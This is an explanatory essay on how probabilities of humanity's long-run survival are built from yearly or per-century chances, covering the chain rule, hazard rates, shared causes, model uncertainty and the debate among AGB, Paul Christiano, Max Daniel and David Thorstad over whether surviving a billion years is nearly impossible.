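# Conjunction arguments, shared causes and extreme probabilities of long-run survival

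## How long-run survival becomes a product of yearly chances

Estimates of how long humanity will last often rest on a conjunction, a claim that is true only if all its parts are true. "Humanity survives the next thousand years" is a conjunction because humanity has to survive every one of those years. Conjunctions with many parts tend to be improbable, since each part could be false, and writers on human extinction have drawn large conclusions from this.

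People have used conjunction arguments to reach opposite conclusions about long-run survival. Some multiply a yearly chance of survival over a very large number of years and conclude that extinction is nearly certain. Others list everything that has to happen before a catastrophe can kill everybody, multiply the chances of those steps, and conclude that humanity is nearly certain to be safe. Both uses came up in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *AGB's Quick takes*, AGB (2020) asked what grounds anyone had for expecting the risk of extinction to fall to extremely low levels, and argued from a conjunction that survival for a billion years was very improbable. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that survival for a billion years is indeed a conjunction of a billion events, one per year, but that extinction next year is also a conjunction, in which Alice dies, Bob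 dies, and so on through the whole population. He thought neither conjunction did much to justify a confident conclusion.

### The chain rule and independence

The chain rule gives the probability of any conjunction. Take the probability of the first event, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and carry on to the end:

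P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

This always holds. It involves no assumption about how the events are related, because the "given" clauses carry whatever relation there is.

Plain multiplication, without the "given" clauses, is a much narrower thing. It requires independence: learning that one event happened does not change the probability of the others. Then P(A₂ given A₁) is the same number as P(A₂), the conditions drop out one after another, and the formula shrinks to

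P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)

Flips of a fair coin are the standard example of independent events. The probability of thirty heads in a row is one half to the thirtieth power, or about one in a billion, and AGB used this example to show that extreme confidence can be reasonable. When events are not independent, multiplying their individual probabilities can give a result that is much too high or much too low.

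If A₂ means "humanity is alive at the end of year 2", then it already includes A₁, survival through year 1, because extinction is permanent. Its unconditional probability is therefore the chance of surviving both years, and multiplying probabilities of this kind would count the dangers of the first year again in every later one. People who multiply yearly chances must have a different kind of event in mind, such as "nothing happens in year 2 that would kill everyone", which can be true or false whether or not anyone is left by then. It makes sense to ask whether events like these are independent, though the answer is not obvious.

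### Hazard rates and cumulative risk

Statisticians who study the lifetimes of patients and machines have a vocabulary for this. They write T for the time of death and define the survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), as the probability of still existing after a given time. The hazard rate is the probability of dying in a period, given survival up to that period. In medicine, for instance, Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, cut each patient's follow-up into intervals and estimate the chance of getting through each one for the patients who are still at risk when it begins. With hazards h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of surviving past the Nth interval is

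S(N) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

This is the chain rule again, with "still alive" as the condition at every step. As *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* points out, conditioning on successive periods keeps the theory simple. The product is exact and does not require independence. But using an estimate of this year's risk for year 700 can be a mistake, because the hazard for year 700 is the risk to a humanity that has already survived 699 years, which may be very different.

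If the hazard stays the same for ever, survival decays exponentially. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, works this out for the human species. Under a constant hazard, the expected remaining lifetime never changes, however long the species has already lasted. An individual person's hazard, by contrast, climbs steeply with age, so the survival curve for a group of people stays high for decades and then drops. The paper tries several shapes of curve for humanity but, according to the paper, nobody knows enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for the species.

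The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of common estimates of the value of preventing extinction, uses a related pair of terms. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separates period risk, the risk within one year or century, from cumulative risk, the risk of at least one catastrophe over the whole span. If the risk is r in every period, and the chances of getting through the periods multiply, the chance of getting through all N of them is (1 − r)^N. Whatever remains is the cumulative risk:

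cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Thorstad mentions 20 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent as examples of a risk per century. The formula turns them into these cumulative risks:

| Risk per century | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | above 99.99999% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When cumulative risk is small, it roughly equals the risk per period times the number of periods. It levels off as it nears 100 percent, while the chance of survival keeps shrinking by a constant factor each period.

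### One yearly figure, two answers

Suppose that humanity has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving any single year, and that the years are independent. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 36.8 percent, so the cumulative risk is 63.2 percent. It has an even chance of lasting about 693 years. Adding up a thousand risks of 0.1 percent would give 100 percent, which is too high because the sum counts a history with two lethal years twice.

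The same yearly figure gives a different long-run chance of survival if the years share a single source of risk. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the world contains a danger that would be fatal in every year, and a 99.9 percent chance that it contains no fatal danger. Each year, considered alone, still has a 99.9 percent chance of containing nothing lethal, but the chance of surviving all thousand years is now also 99.9 percent. The first year's hazard is 0.1 percent and every later hazard is zero, because if humanity is alive after one year, the world must contain no fatal danger.

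Both calculations are correct. The yearly chances alone are consistent with any long-run survival chance from 0 to 99.9 percent. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the years are connected.

### Shared causes and conditional independence

In the second version of the example, the years have a shared cause, meaning one condition that makes many of the component events all more likely or all less likely. In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made such causes central to his account of why events are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for one of his illustrations, a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant.

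The food has a 10 percent chance of being tainted. Each lead actor has an 80 percent chance of falling seriously ill if it is tainted and a 10 percent chance if it is not, which makes 17 percent overall (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). The chance of losing both leads on the same night is 7.3 percent, found by multiplying their chances separately for tainted and untainted food and then weighting the two results (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01). Someone who knew only the 17 percent figure and multiplied it by itself would get 2.9 percent, when the correct figure is about two and a half times as high.

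Multiplication does work within each of the two cases. Once we know that the food was bad, learning that the leading lady is ill doesn't change the chance that the leading man is ill too. Events that are independent once some further fact is known are called conditionally independent. For somebody who doesn't know about the food, her illness raises the chance that he is ill from 17 percent to about 43 percent. If both are ill, the probability that the food was bad rises from 10 percent to nearly 88 percent.

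Independence therefore depends partly on what one already knows. For survival, the further fact might be the true level of risk. Given that level, the years could well be independent, like flips of a coin with a known bias. But nobody knows the level, and to someone unsure of it, each year that passes safely is a little evidence that the risk is low. AGB accepted this even while making the argument from conjunction, and agreed that a humanity that had already lasted 500,000 millennia should have excellent odds of lasting one more.

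A lasting weakness that makes every century more dangerous is a shared cause, just as a lasting protection is. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cautions that when disasters are correlated strongly enough, the basic survival curve can mislead, because it shows an average over possible histories and not the tail risks.

### A probability inside a model and a credence about the world

The figure of 36.8 percent is a probability within a model in which the chance of survival each year is 99.9 percent and the years are independent. A credence, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability, must also allow for the possibility that these assumptions are false. Doubt about whether a model is the right one is called model uncertainty.

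Max Daniel, another participant in the forum discussion, illustrated the difference with AGB's coin. Suppose a stranger takes a coin from his pocket and asks how likely it is to come up heads thirty times in a row. If the coin is fair, the chance is about one in a billion. But the coin might be heavily biased towards heads. Daniel thought a person could defensibly be 99.99 percent sure that it is not, but hardly 99.9999999 percent sure. If the remaining one chance in 10,000 is that both sides are heads, the credence in thirty heads should be about one in 10,000. That is roughly 100,000 times the figure from the fair-coin model, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

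Daniel took the general point from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about scientific reports that put tiny probabilities on catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report supplies only the probability of X given A. The probability a reader wants is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

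In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a flawed argument may never be retracted.

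Extra uncertainty is as likely to lower a middling probability as to raise it. When the report's figure is one in a billion, however, almost any alternative is higher, so the correction raises it. For the same reason, the correction lowers a figure extremely close to certainty. It therefore affects both uses of the conjunction argument. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it.

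The same paper contains a careful use of multiplication. Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its background theory, the adequacy of its model and the correctness of its calculations. They apply the chain rule and keep the probability that the model is adequate conditional on the theory being adequate. They drop the condition only for the calculations, reasoning that whether somebody did the sums correctly does not depend on whether the theory was any good.

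### What counts as an extreme probability

In this debate, an extreme probability is roughly one below 1 percent or above 99 percent, and often far beyond those marks. This boundary is a convention, and the participants argued about it. AGB, who has a background in finance, suspected that people stop at 99 percent only because they think in percentages. Someone used to basis points, which are hundredths of a percent, might naturally use one basis point for something very unlikely. Christiano denied that his reluctance to go past 99 percent had to do with units, and said that the burden of proof grows as a probability approaches 1. A forum user called Linch later offered a rough empirical reason for caution, guessing that when fairly good forecasters are utterly confident about a new and well-defined question, they are wrong between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time, sometimes because they misread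 the question.

None of them thought that extreme probabilities were always mistaken. Daniel agreed that it is reasonable to be almost certain of not dying in the next second, since practically every model one might hold leads to that conclusion. AGB pointed out that nobody can avoid extreme probabilities over very long spans. A billion years is a million millennia. If the chance of surviving each millennium, given survival until then, is never more than 99.99 percent, the chance of surviving them all is far below 0.01 percent. A moderate probability for the whole span therefore requires extreme ones for a great many of the millennia in it.

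## The case that very long survival is almost impossible

If nobody can avoid extreme confidence about humanity's survival over a billion years, the only question is which claim to hold with that confidence, as AGB told Christiano. Pessimists are nearly certain that humanity will not survive the whole billion years.

### An even chance at every doubling

In a December 2020 post, AGB disputed an argument common among longtermists, who think that protecting the far future is a moral priority. They reason that the future is so uncertain that it is hard to be more than 99 percent confident that humanity will be gone within a billion years, which leaves at least a 1 percent chance that it survives that long. AGB suspected that people who argue this way have not grasped how long a billion years is, and had noticed that they sometimes give oddly similar estimates for a million years.

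AGB's own estimate starts from the age of civilisation, about 10,000 years, and applies the Lindy rule, a common rule of thumb for things with unknown lifetimes. Under this rule, anything has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. Civilisation therefore has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. If it does, it will be 20,000 years old and have a 50 percent chance of surviving another 20,000. The chance of reaching a given age halves each time that age doubles.

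| Age of civilisation | Halvings needed | Chance of reaching that age |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years | 1 | 50% |
| 40,000 years | 2 | 25% |
| 80,000 years | 3 | 12.5% |
| 1 million years | between 6 and 7 | 1% |
| 1 billion years | between 16 and 17 | 0.001% |

On this reasoning, the chance of surviving a billion years is a thousandth of the chance of surviving a million, so a person who gives similar figures for both is reasoning very differently.

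Each 50 percent is the chance of surviving a period given survival up to that point, so AGB's argument does not require the periods to be independent. Christiano objects that a conjunction proves little without an argument about independence. To apply here, that objection has to challenge the 50 percent estimates themselves, which might rise towards 100 percent as civilisation gets older.

The rule already assumes that risk falls greatly as civilisation ages. Its last few steps cover hundreds of millions of years, yet each only halves the chance of survival, just as the first 10,000 years do. If the risk instead stayed at its initial level, the chance of survival would halve every 10,000 years. A billion years would then require 100,000 halvings, and the resulting probability would have more than 30,000 zeros after the decimal point.

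Counting from the origin of the human species instead of civilisation still leaves the estimate far below 1 percent. The species is about twenty times older, as AGB pointed out, so the estimate rises twentyfold, to about 0.02 percent. A much older starting point would raise it much more, and AGB said that Christiano's proposal to count from the origin of intelligent life was the part of the discussion most likely to change their thinking.

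### One in a billion per year

AGB also pointed out that a 50 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years implies a risk of about 0.007 percent a year, which looks very optimistic next to most estimates AGB had seen of the present risk from known dangers. AGB thought those dangers were also growing, whereas under the Lindy rule the risk falls as civilisation ages.

With a constant hazard rate h, the expected remaining lifetime is 1/h years, so an expected billion years requires a hazard rate of one in a billion per year, or 0.0000001 percent, about 70,000 times lower than 0.007 percent. AGB wanted longtermists to describe a plausible future in which the risk falls that far. The usual answers were a superintelligent AI that reliably serves human interests, or settlements in space. AGB found these answers vague and short of numbers, and asked for one that dealt with the remaining dangers.

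AGB also doubted that people would keep trying over such a period. Before coming across effective altruism, AGB would have given humanity less than a 50 percent chance of surviving to 2150 and less than a 10 percent chance of surviving to 3000. AGB cited a Yale survey in which 39 percent of respondents put the odds of global warming ending the human race at 50 percent or more. AGB thought that society still does too little about the climate, so there is little hope that it will deal with the less likely threats that are sure to arise over the centuries. This is weak evidence, because the survey measures public fear rather than danger and AGB offered the argument as a gut response.

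Figures like 0.001 percent may strike many people as overconfident. AGB argued that this reluctance comes from thinking in percentages, and asked Christiano to imagine a world that counts probabilities in millionths. A cautious person there might say that nobody should go above 999,999 without a good argument, but would have no obvious reason to stop at 990,000, which is 99 percent. The example shows that 99 percent is not a natural limit. It doesn't give a reason to go past 99 percent in any particular case, so the argument still depends on the halving calculation and the estimates of present risk.

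### Fixed rates, from Stern to the fossil record

Economists multiply yearly survival chances to decide how much weight to give future welfare. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, gave equal weight on ethical grounds to people's welfare whenever they live, except for a discount to reflect the chance that humanity will have died out by then. It set that risk at 0.1 percent a year, so welfare t years ahead got a weight of roughly 0.999^t. These weights add up to about 1,000 over an endless future, so endless welfare at today's level counts for about as much as a thousand years of it at full weight.

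Matthew Rendall writes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that, at this rate, humanity has barely a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. It has a 99.3 percent chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began. Written as a decimal, its chance of surviving a billion years has more than 434,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit.

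Rendall, a critic of the pessimistic argument, finds the figure for a century plausible, if depressing, but thinks that the other two make survival look far too unlikely. He concludes that something is wrong with applying one fixed rate. He also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. A tenfold cut, to 0.01 percent a year, raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years to 37 percent. But the chance of surviving a billion years still has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point, so the pessimist can accept Ng's correction, and even a second tenfold cut, and still conclude that very long survival is almost impossible.

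Biology offers some support for a fixed extinction rate. According to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, studies of a wide variety of species and larger taxonomic groups suggest that a constant risk over time approximates extinction well. At a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving beyond time t is e^(−μt). Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), put the lifespan of a typical mammal species at 1 to 2 million years, while the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. If humanity is a typical mammal species with an expected 2 million years ahead of it, its chance of surviving the full billion is e^(−500), or about one in 10^217. That figure excludes human-made dangers. The calculation assumes that humanity is a typical mammal species, which it may not be, since it can deflect asteroids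 and store food for bad years.

The same biological work is also evidence against the higher rates. *An upper bound* uses humanity's survival so far to rule out past extinction rates above 6.9 × 10^-5 a year, because a species facing more than that would almost certainly be gone by now. This limit happens to be about the same as AGB's 0.007 percent. Stern's rate is about fourteen times higher, so it cannot describe the risk humanity has faced for most of its history, and it makes sense only if new dangers have raised the risk recently. Anyone who holds Stern's rate fixed for the next billion years is therefore assuming that the risk will stay constant for all that time, even though it rose sharply very recently.

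Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate for a recent rise in risk. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, published in August 2026, builds a hazard model around documented nuclear close calls. Under plausible assumptions, a civilisation that keeps its nuclear forces on high alert faces a risk of roughly 0.1 to 1 percent a year, or a median survival time of decades to centuries. The low end of that range matches Stern's rate and the high end is ten times greater, though the paper's rates are for the end of a civilisation, which some people might outlive. The paper ties the risk to particular arrangements, such as a policy of launching on warning of an attack, and finds that it appears to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, which makes it hard to treat as constant.

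Some pessimists multiply across threats instead of years. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) supposes that civilisations face N statistically independent threats. For each threat, it treats the fraction of civilisations that survive as completely unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average of such a fraction is one half, so before any further evidence a civilisation's chance of surviving all the threats is

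½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^(−N)

With ten threats, the average chance of surviving them all is about one in a thousand. With seventeen, it is about one in 130,000, close to AGB's figure for a billion years. The typical chance is lower than the average, because a few lucky combinations pull the average up. With ten threats, there is an even chance that fewer than one civilisation in 15,000 survives them all.

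However, starting each threat at even odds is hard to defend, because splitting one threat into two would halve humanity's estimated chance of survival even though nothing about the world had changed. Counting natural and engineered pandemics separately, for example, would have this effect.

### The risk per century that a billion years would need

Thorstad asks what it would take to give humanity even a tiny chance of lasting a billion years. He is responding to a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives in total. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-8, a millionth of one percentage point, would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

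Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 in risk is less trivial than it sounds. He must mean an absolute reduction, which subtracts 10^-8 from the risk, rather than a relative one, which removes only that fraction of the risk. He must also mean cumulative risk over the billion years, since otherwise the reduction would not amount to a 10^-8 chance of all those lives. After such a reduction, humanity must have at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving for a billion years, and Thorstad calculates what this implies for the risk in each century.

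A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk in every century is r, the chance of surviving them all is

P(S) = (1 − r)^10,000,000

Setting P(S) to 10^-8 and solving for r gives

r = 1 − (10^-8)^(1/10,000,000) ≈ (8 × ln 10) / 10,000,000 ≈ 1.84 × 10^-6

Thorstad's argument appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2024. In the 2023 working paper, the answer is given as 1.6 × 10^-6, which is slightly too low. At that level of risk, the chance of survival would be about 1.1 × 10^-7, eleven times the target. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because on either figure the risk must be near one in a million per century.

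Many longtermists think the present risk is far higher than this. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it at 16.6 percent for this century, and a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, whose participants gave a median estimate of 19 percent. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 percent chance of collapsing by the century's end, though a collapse need not kill everyone. Getting from 15 or 20 percent to Thorstad's threshold would require an unprecedented reduction in the risk per century, by a factor of about 100,000, even though the cumulative risk would fall only minutely.

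The same formula gives the highest constant risk that is compatible with better odds.

| Chance of lasting a billion years | Highest constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 543,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 869,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 14 million |

The risk must fall about 90,000-fold from Ord's 16.6 percent to reach the first row, but only another 27-fold to reach the last. So almost all of the difficulty is in getting the risk near this range. If the risk fell that far and stayed there, survival for a billion years would soon stop looking remarkable. Thorstad doesn't expect that to happen, and says in a footnote that humanity will probably die out far sooner.

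He also doubts that people alive today have much influence over cumulative risk. They may be able to lower the risk in their own century, and with luck in a few later ones, but they can hardly expect to lower it by many orders of magnitude a million centuries from now. He therefore thinks the value of present efforts should depend on period risk.

High risk in every century also leaves less of a future to protect. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model, as Thorstad describes it, a population of ten billion lasts for a million years unless a biological catastrophe ends it. Thorstad adds the other dangers. If the total risk is r per century, humanity can expect to complete about (1 − r)/r centuries. That is four centuries at a risk of 20 percent and 99 at 1 percent, compared with ten thousand in the original model.

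The change can make an otherwise attractive investment a poor one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that biosecurity spending would save a year of life for between $31 and $1,600, using one of three estimates of biological risk. Thorstad's range is $12,500 to $625,000 if the total risk is 20 percent per century, but almost the same as theirs if it is 1 percent. This part of the case therefore depends on the risk being very high as well as lasting.

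Thorstad's argument continues to draw replies. In December 2025, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disputed it in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, while praising Thorstad's objections to effective altruism as consistently thoughtful.

### Whether one rate can stand for ten million centuries

The assumption that r is the same in every century drew an objection early on. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) gives a plainer version of the argument, which Thorstad wrote for his blog and Eevee, a forum user, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. Dan Keys, a commenter, asked what the one-in-a-million figure referred to, and in what sense anybody still had to achieve it, since he already thought that humanity had a better than 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years. He suggested that the figure might be an average over ten million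 different centuries, or might mark the first century in which the risk drops below that level. It might also belong to a model in which all centuries are equally dangerous, which he found implausible.

Dan preferred to divide the future into two stages. In his example, humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 percent chance of then surviving a billion. People today can affect only the first stage. To raise the chance of surviving a billion years by 10^-8, they have to raise the chance of surviving the first thousand from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. The 100,000-fold reduction disappears, so the task looks modest again.

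It has disappeared because the second stage already contains it. A 0.01 percent chance of lasting for nearly ten million centuries corresponds to a constant risk of about 9 × 10^-7 per century, or just under one in a million. Dan's figures are bleak by most people's standards, but they still imply that the risk will become extremely low for anyone who survives the first thousand years.

Thorstad replied two days later that putting the chance of survival above 10^-8 is itself a fairly strong claim about the risk per century. Bostrom's case was slightly more demanding, since it involved lowering cumulative risk by a further 10^-8 from its current level. Thorstad had used the simpler calculation partly because he expected most academic readers to already find a risk as low as one in a million per century implausible.

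He suggested treating the constant rate roughly as an average. He thought this reasonable if the risk varies little from century to century, but a bad idea if it varies a lot, because an average then makes the future look too valuable. For example, if the first of two centuries carries a 50 percent risk and the second none, humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving both. Using the average risk of 25 percent for each century gives a 56 percent chance. Replacing a known series of unequal risks with their average always overstates the chance of surviving them all. Thorstad and Dan disagree about how low the average will be.

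That depends on whether the risk falls. Thorstad accepted that a strong decline would produce something like a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety, but he wanted a reason to expect one. On a standard account, technology drives the risk, and technology is advancing quickly, which suggests that the risk will rise. He complained that effective altruists are sometimes quick to build models and attach probabilities to them, even though "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument."

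By that standard, a constant rate also needs an argument. Fast-advancing technology is a reason to doubt that the risk will fall soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will fall during the millions of centuries after that. Nearly all the factors in Thorstad's product come from those later centuries.

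## The reply that shared causes break the multiplication

Nobody can estimate the risk in each of those later centuries separately, so pessimists apply a rate from the present or the past. In a January 2021 reply to AGB, Paul Christiano objected that writing survival as a conjunction does not help anyone reach an extreme probability unless they also have an argument that the years are independent.

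### Two conjunctions of a billion events

Christiano compared survival with extinction next year, which requires Alice to die, Bob to die, and so on for everyone else. Suppose each of eight billion people has a 1 percent chance of dying next year. Multiplying those chances gives a probability with almost 16 billion zeros after the decimal point. If the multiplication were sound, we could rule out extinction next year without knowing anything about asteroids, viruses or nuclear weapons.

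Nobody reasons like this, because a single catastrophe could kill everyone. A large enough asteroid would kill Alice, Bob and everyone else together. The chance of extinction is therefore at least the chance that such an asteroid strikes, which does not depend on the size of the population. Estimating how likely extinction is requires estimating the chance of catastrophes like this one.

Survival for a billion years has the same structure. One condition, such as a civilisation stable enough to withstand whatever happens to it, would ensure that humanity survives every year. The chance of surviving the whole span is at least the chance that humanity builds such a civilisation and that it lasts. Christiano wrote that here too "we need to address the probability of those common causes directly."

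Christiano expected the objection that the deaths in the extinction example are obviously connected. If all but one of the population have died, there has evidently been some catastrophe, and the last person will probably die too. He replied that years of survival are connected in the same way. If humanity has survived 999,999,999 years, it has evidently found some way of staying safe and will probably survive one more.

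The comparison is imperfect because an asteroid has to strike only once, while a stabilising condition has to last for a billion years. A pessimist may doubt that anything made by people could last that long. But this is a doubt about how probable the shared cause is, and the pessimist should argue for it directly, since multiplying yearly chances doesn't support it.

The number of years in a billion-year span doesn't by itself determine the chance of surviving it, because anyone can divide the same span into as many or as few parts as they like. Suppose somebody feels that 99.9 percent is a suitably cautious chance of surviving each part, whatever its length.

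| How the billion years are divided | Number of parts | Chance of surviving them all at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| Periods of 100 million years | 10 | 99% |
| Periods of a million years | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| Millennia | 1 million | 434 zeros after the decimal point |
| Years | 1 billion | more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point |

These rows describe the same billion years. Their results differ because 99.9 percent is a strong claim about 100 million years and a weak one about a single year. Anyone who changes the length of the parts has to change the chance for each part to match, and then every way of dividing the span gives the same answer. The number of parts therefore doesn't matter in itself, and the answer depends on the chance for each part and how the parts are connected.

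### A lower bound on the chance of survival

Christiano's argument leads to a simple inequality. Call a world safe if some lasting condition in it keeps the yearly risk of extinction negligible. Let W be the claim that humanity's world is or will become safe in this sense, and S the claim that humanity survives for a billion years. Then

P(S) = P(W) × P(S given W) + P(not-W) × P(S given not-W)

The second half of the sum cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the total smaller:

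P(S) ≥ P(W) × P(S given W)

Someone who gives a safe world a 1 percent chance, and survival in a safe world a 90 percent chance, must give survival at least a 0.9 percent chance, however hopeless they think the other 99 percent of possibilities are. To accept AGB's estimate of 0.001 percent, they would have to put the chance of a safe world below about one in 90,000. To accept the figure that follows from holding the Stern Review's rate fixed for ever, they would have to give a safe world a probability with more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point.

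A world that sounds safe may still not be safe enough for humanity to survive a billion years. In explaining Thorstad's argument, Bentham's Bulldog supposes a risk of only 0.001 percent per thousand years, which is one in 100 million per year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a billion years is 0.0045 percent. At one in a billion per year the chance is 37 percent, and at one in ten billion it is 90 percent. A looser definition of safety makes a safe world more probable but survival in it less probable, so an optimist has to use the same definition when estimating both.

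Max Daniel's coin example shows how a small suspicion can mostly determine the probability of a long run of heads. If an observer thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, their credence in thirty heads in a row must be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the fair-coin figure of 10^-9.

The later factors in the watcher's product are much larger than the early ones, because the watcher doesn't know at the start which coin it is. After ten heads in a row, the probability that the coin has two heads has grown from one in a million to about one in a thousand. After twenty it is 51 percent, and the chance of another head has risen from 50 to 76 percent. After thirty, the watcher should be 99.9 percent sure that the coin has two heads.

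Daniel judged how small the suspicion of a safe world could reasonably be by asking how much of one's picture of the world would have to be wrong for a scenario to come true. If the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, were going to destroy the Earth, fundamental physics would have to be badly mistaken, and people can be very confident that it isn't. A very long future seemed to him at least plausibly consistent with known physics and with reasonable theories of cultural evolution, technology and economics, so he gave it a higher credence than destruction by the collider. The test removes one reason for an extremely low credence, but there may be others. An outcome can be consistent with physics and still be very improbable, like thirty heads in thirty tosses of a fair coin.

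### The chance that the pessimist's argument is flawed

Even a pessimist who can't imagine a safe world in any detail has to allow for one, because the argument against it might contain a mistake. The formula from Ord and colleagues applies here, with survival in place of the catastrophe and A as the claim that the pessimist's argument is sound. Suppose the argument puts the chance of survival at 0.001 percent, the argument has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving if it is unsound. The overall chance of survival is then about 1 percent, a thousand times the argument's figure.

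In the cases that Ord and colleagues discuss, even a small chance of an error in the argument is much larger than the probability being estimated. One influential safety analysis, for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, used around thirty steps to put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times that bound. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning about its safety.

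The pessimist's product takes far fewer steps, and its arithmetic is easy to check. The weak step is the choice of model, especially the assumption that the present rate will hold over a future vastly longer than recorded history. Ord and colleagues recall that Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its temperature and the way it conducts heat, and got between 20 and 40 million years. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Kelvin's contemporaries could have allowed for the chance that his model was flawed without knowing what the flaw was.

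Christiano raised the same kind of doubt about AGB's halving rule. He thought one might equally count from the origin of intelligent life. If intelligent life is, say, 500 million years old, the rule gives it a one in three chance of lasting another billion years. Someone who is 99 percent sure that civilisation is the right thing to count from, and gives the remaining 1 percent to intelligent life, gets about 0.33 percent, more than 300 times AGB's figure. Christiano argued that an extreme answer requires extreme confidence in one way of estimating. But intelligent life could last a billion years without humanity, so its chance of survival is at best an optimistic estimate of humanity's.

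Ord and colleagues reject the objections that their method would forbid all small probabilities and that it undermines itself. People must get some tiny probabilities right to run lotteries. On the second objection, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their paper's argument is wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. A report's figure of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million, because almost all of the total comes from the 10 percent chance that the argument is right.

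The difficult term is P(S given not-A), the chance of survival if the pessimist's argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that its counterpart in the collider case is the hardest part of their formula to estimate. An argument for doom can be wrong even if its conclusion is true. For example, the assumption of a constant rate might be wrong because the risk is going to rise, which would make survival even less likely than the pessimist thought. Doubt about the model supports optimism only to the extent that the model may overstate the risk, so we still have to estimate how probable a safe world is.

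### AGB's rejoinder and the evidence that survival provides

AGB answered that a long conjunction requires extreme credences about either the whole span or its parts. One could try to define a class of events about which extreme credences are unreasonable, and AGB thought that Ord and colleagues might be attempting this. But no event in that class could be a conjunction of a great many others in it. Survival over a billion years seems to violate this condition, since surviving the whole span and surviving one particular millennium in the distant future both look like open questions.

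The same reply came up again years later. The philosopher Richard Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) argued that people should give some credence to a "time of perils" followed by lasting safety. Toby Crisford, a forum user, responded with two imaginary people. Person A gives this hypothesis a 10 percent chance, while Person B gives it a chance of 10^-20 and sounds wildly overconfident. Both are then asked for the risk of extinction in one particular century after the dangerous period, assuming humanity reaches that century. Person B can say one in a thousand, but Person A has to give a minute figure and now sounds like the overconfident one.

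AGB had already suggested Christiano's best answer, which would be to put the extreme confidence inside the product, in the chance of surviving each later period. On AGB's account, the shared cause justifies this confidence because having survived for a very long time is overwhelming evidence of living in the kind of world where long survival is possible.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a person has a 1 percent credence that the world is safe, with a risk so low that it can count as zero, and a 99 percent credence that the risk is AGB's 0.007 percent a year for ever. In the dangerous world, humanity has a chance of 0.99993^100,000 of lasting 100,000 years, or about 0.09 percent. In the safe world it is certain to last that long. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in the safe world after 100,000 years of survival should be

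0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00091) ≈ 0.92

The 1 percent has become 92 percent, and the yearly risk, averaged over the two worlds, has fallen accordingly.

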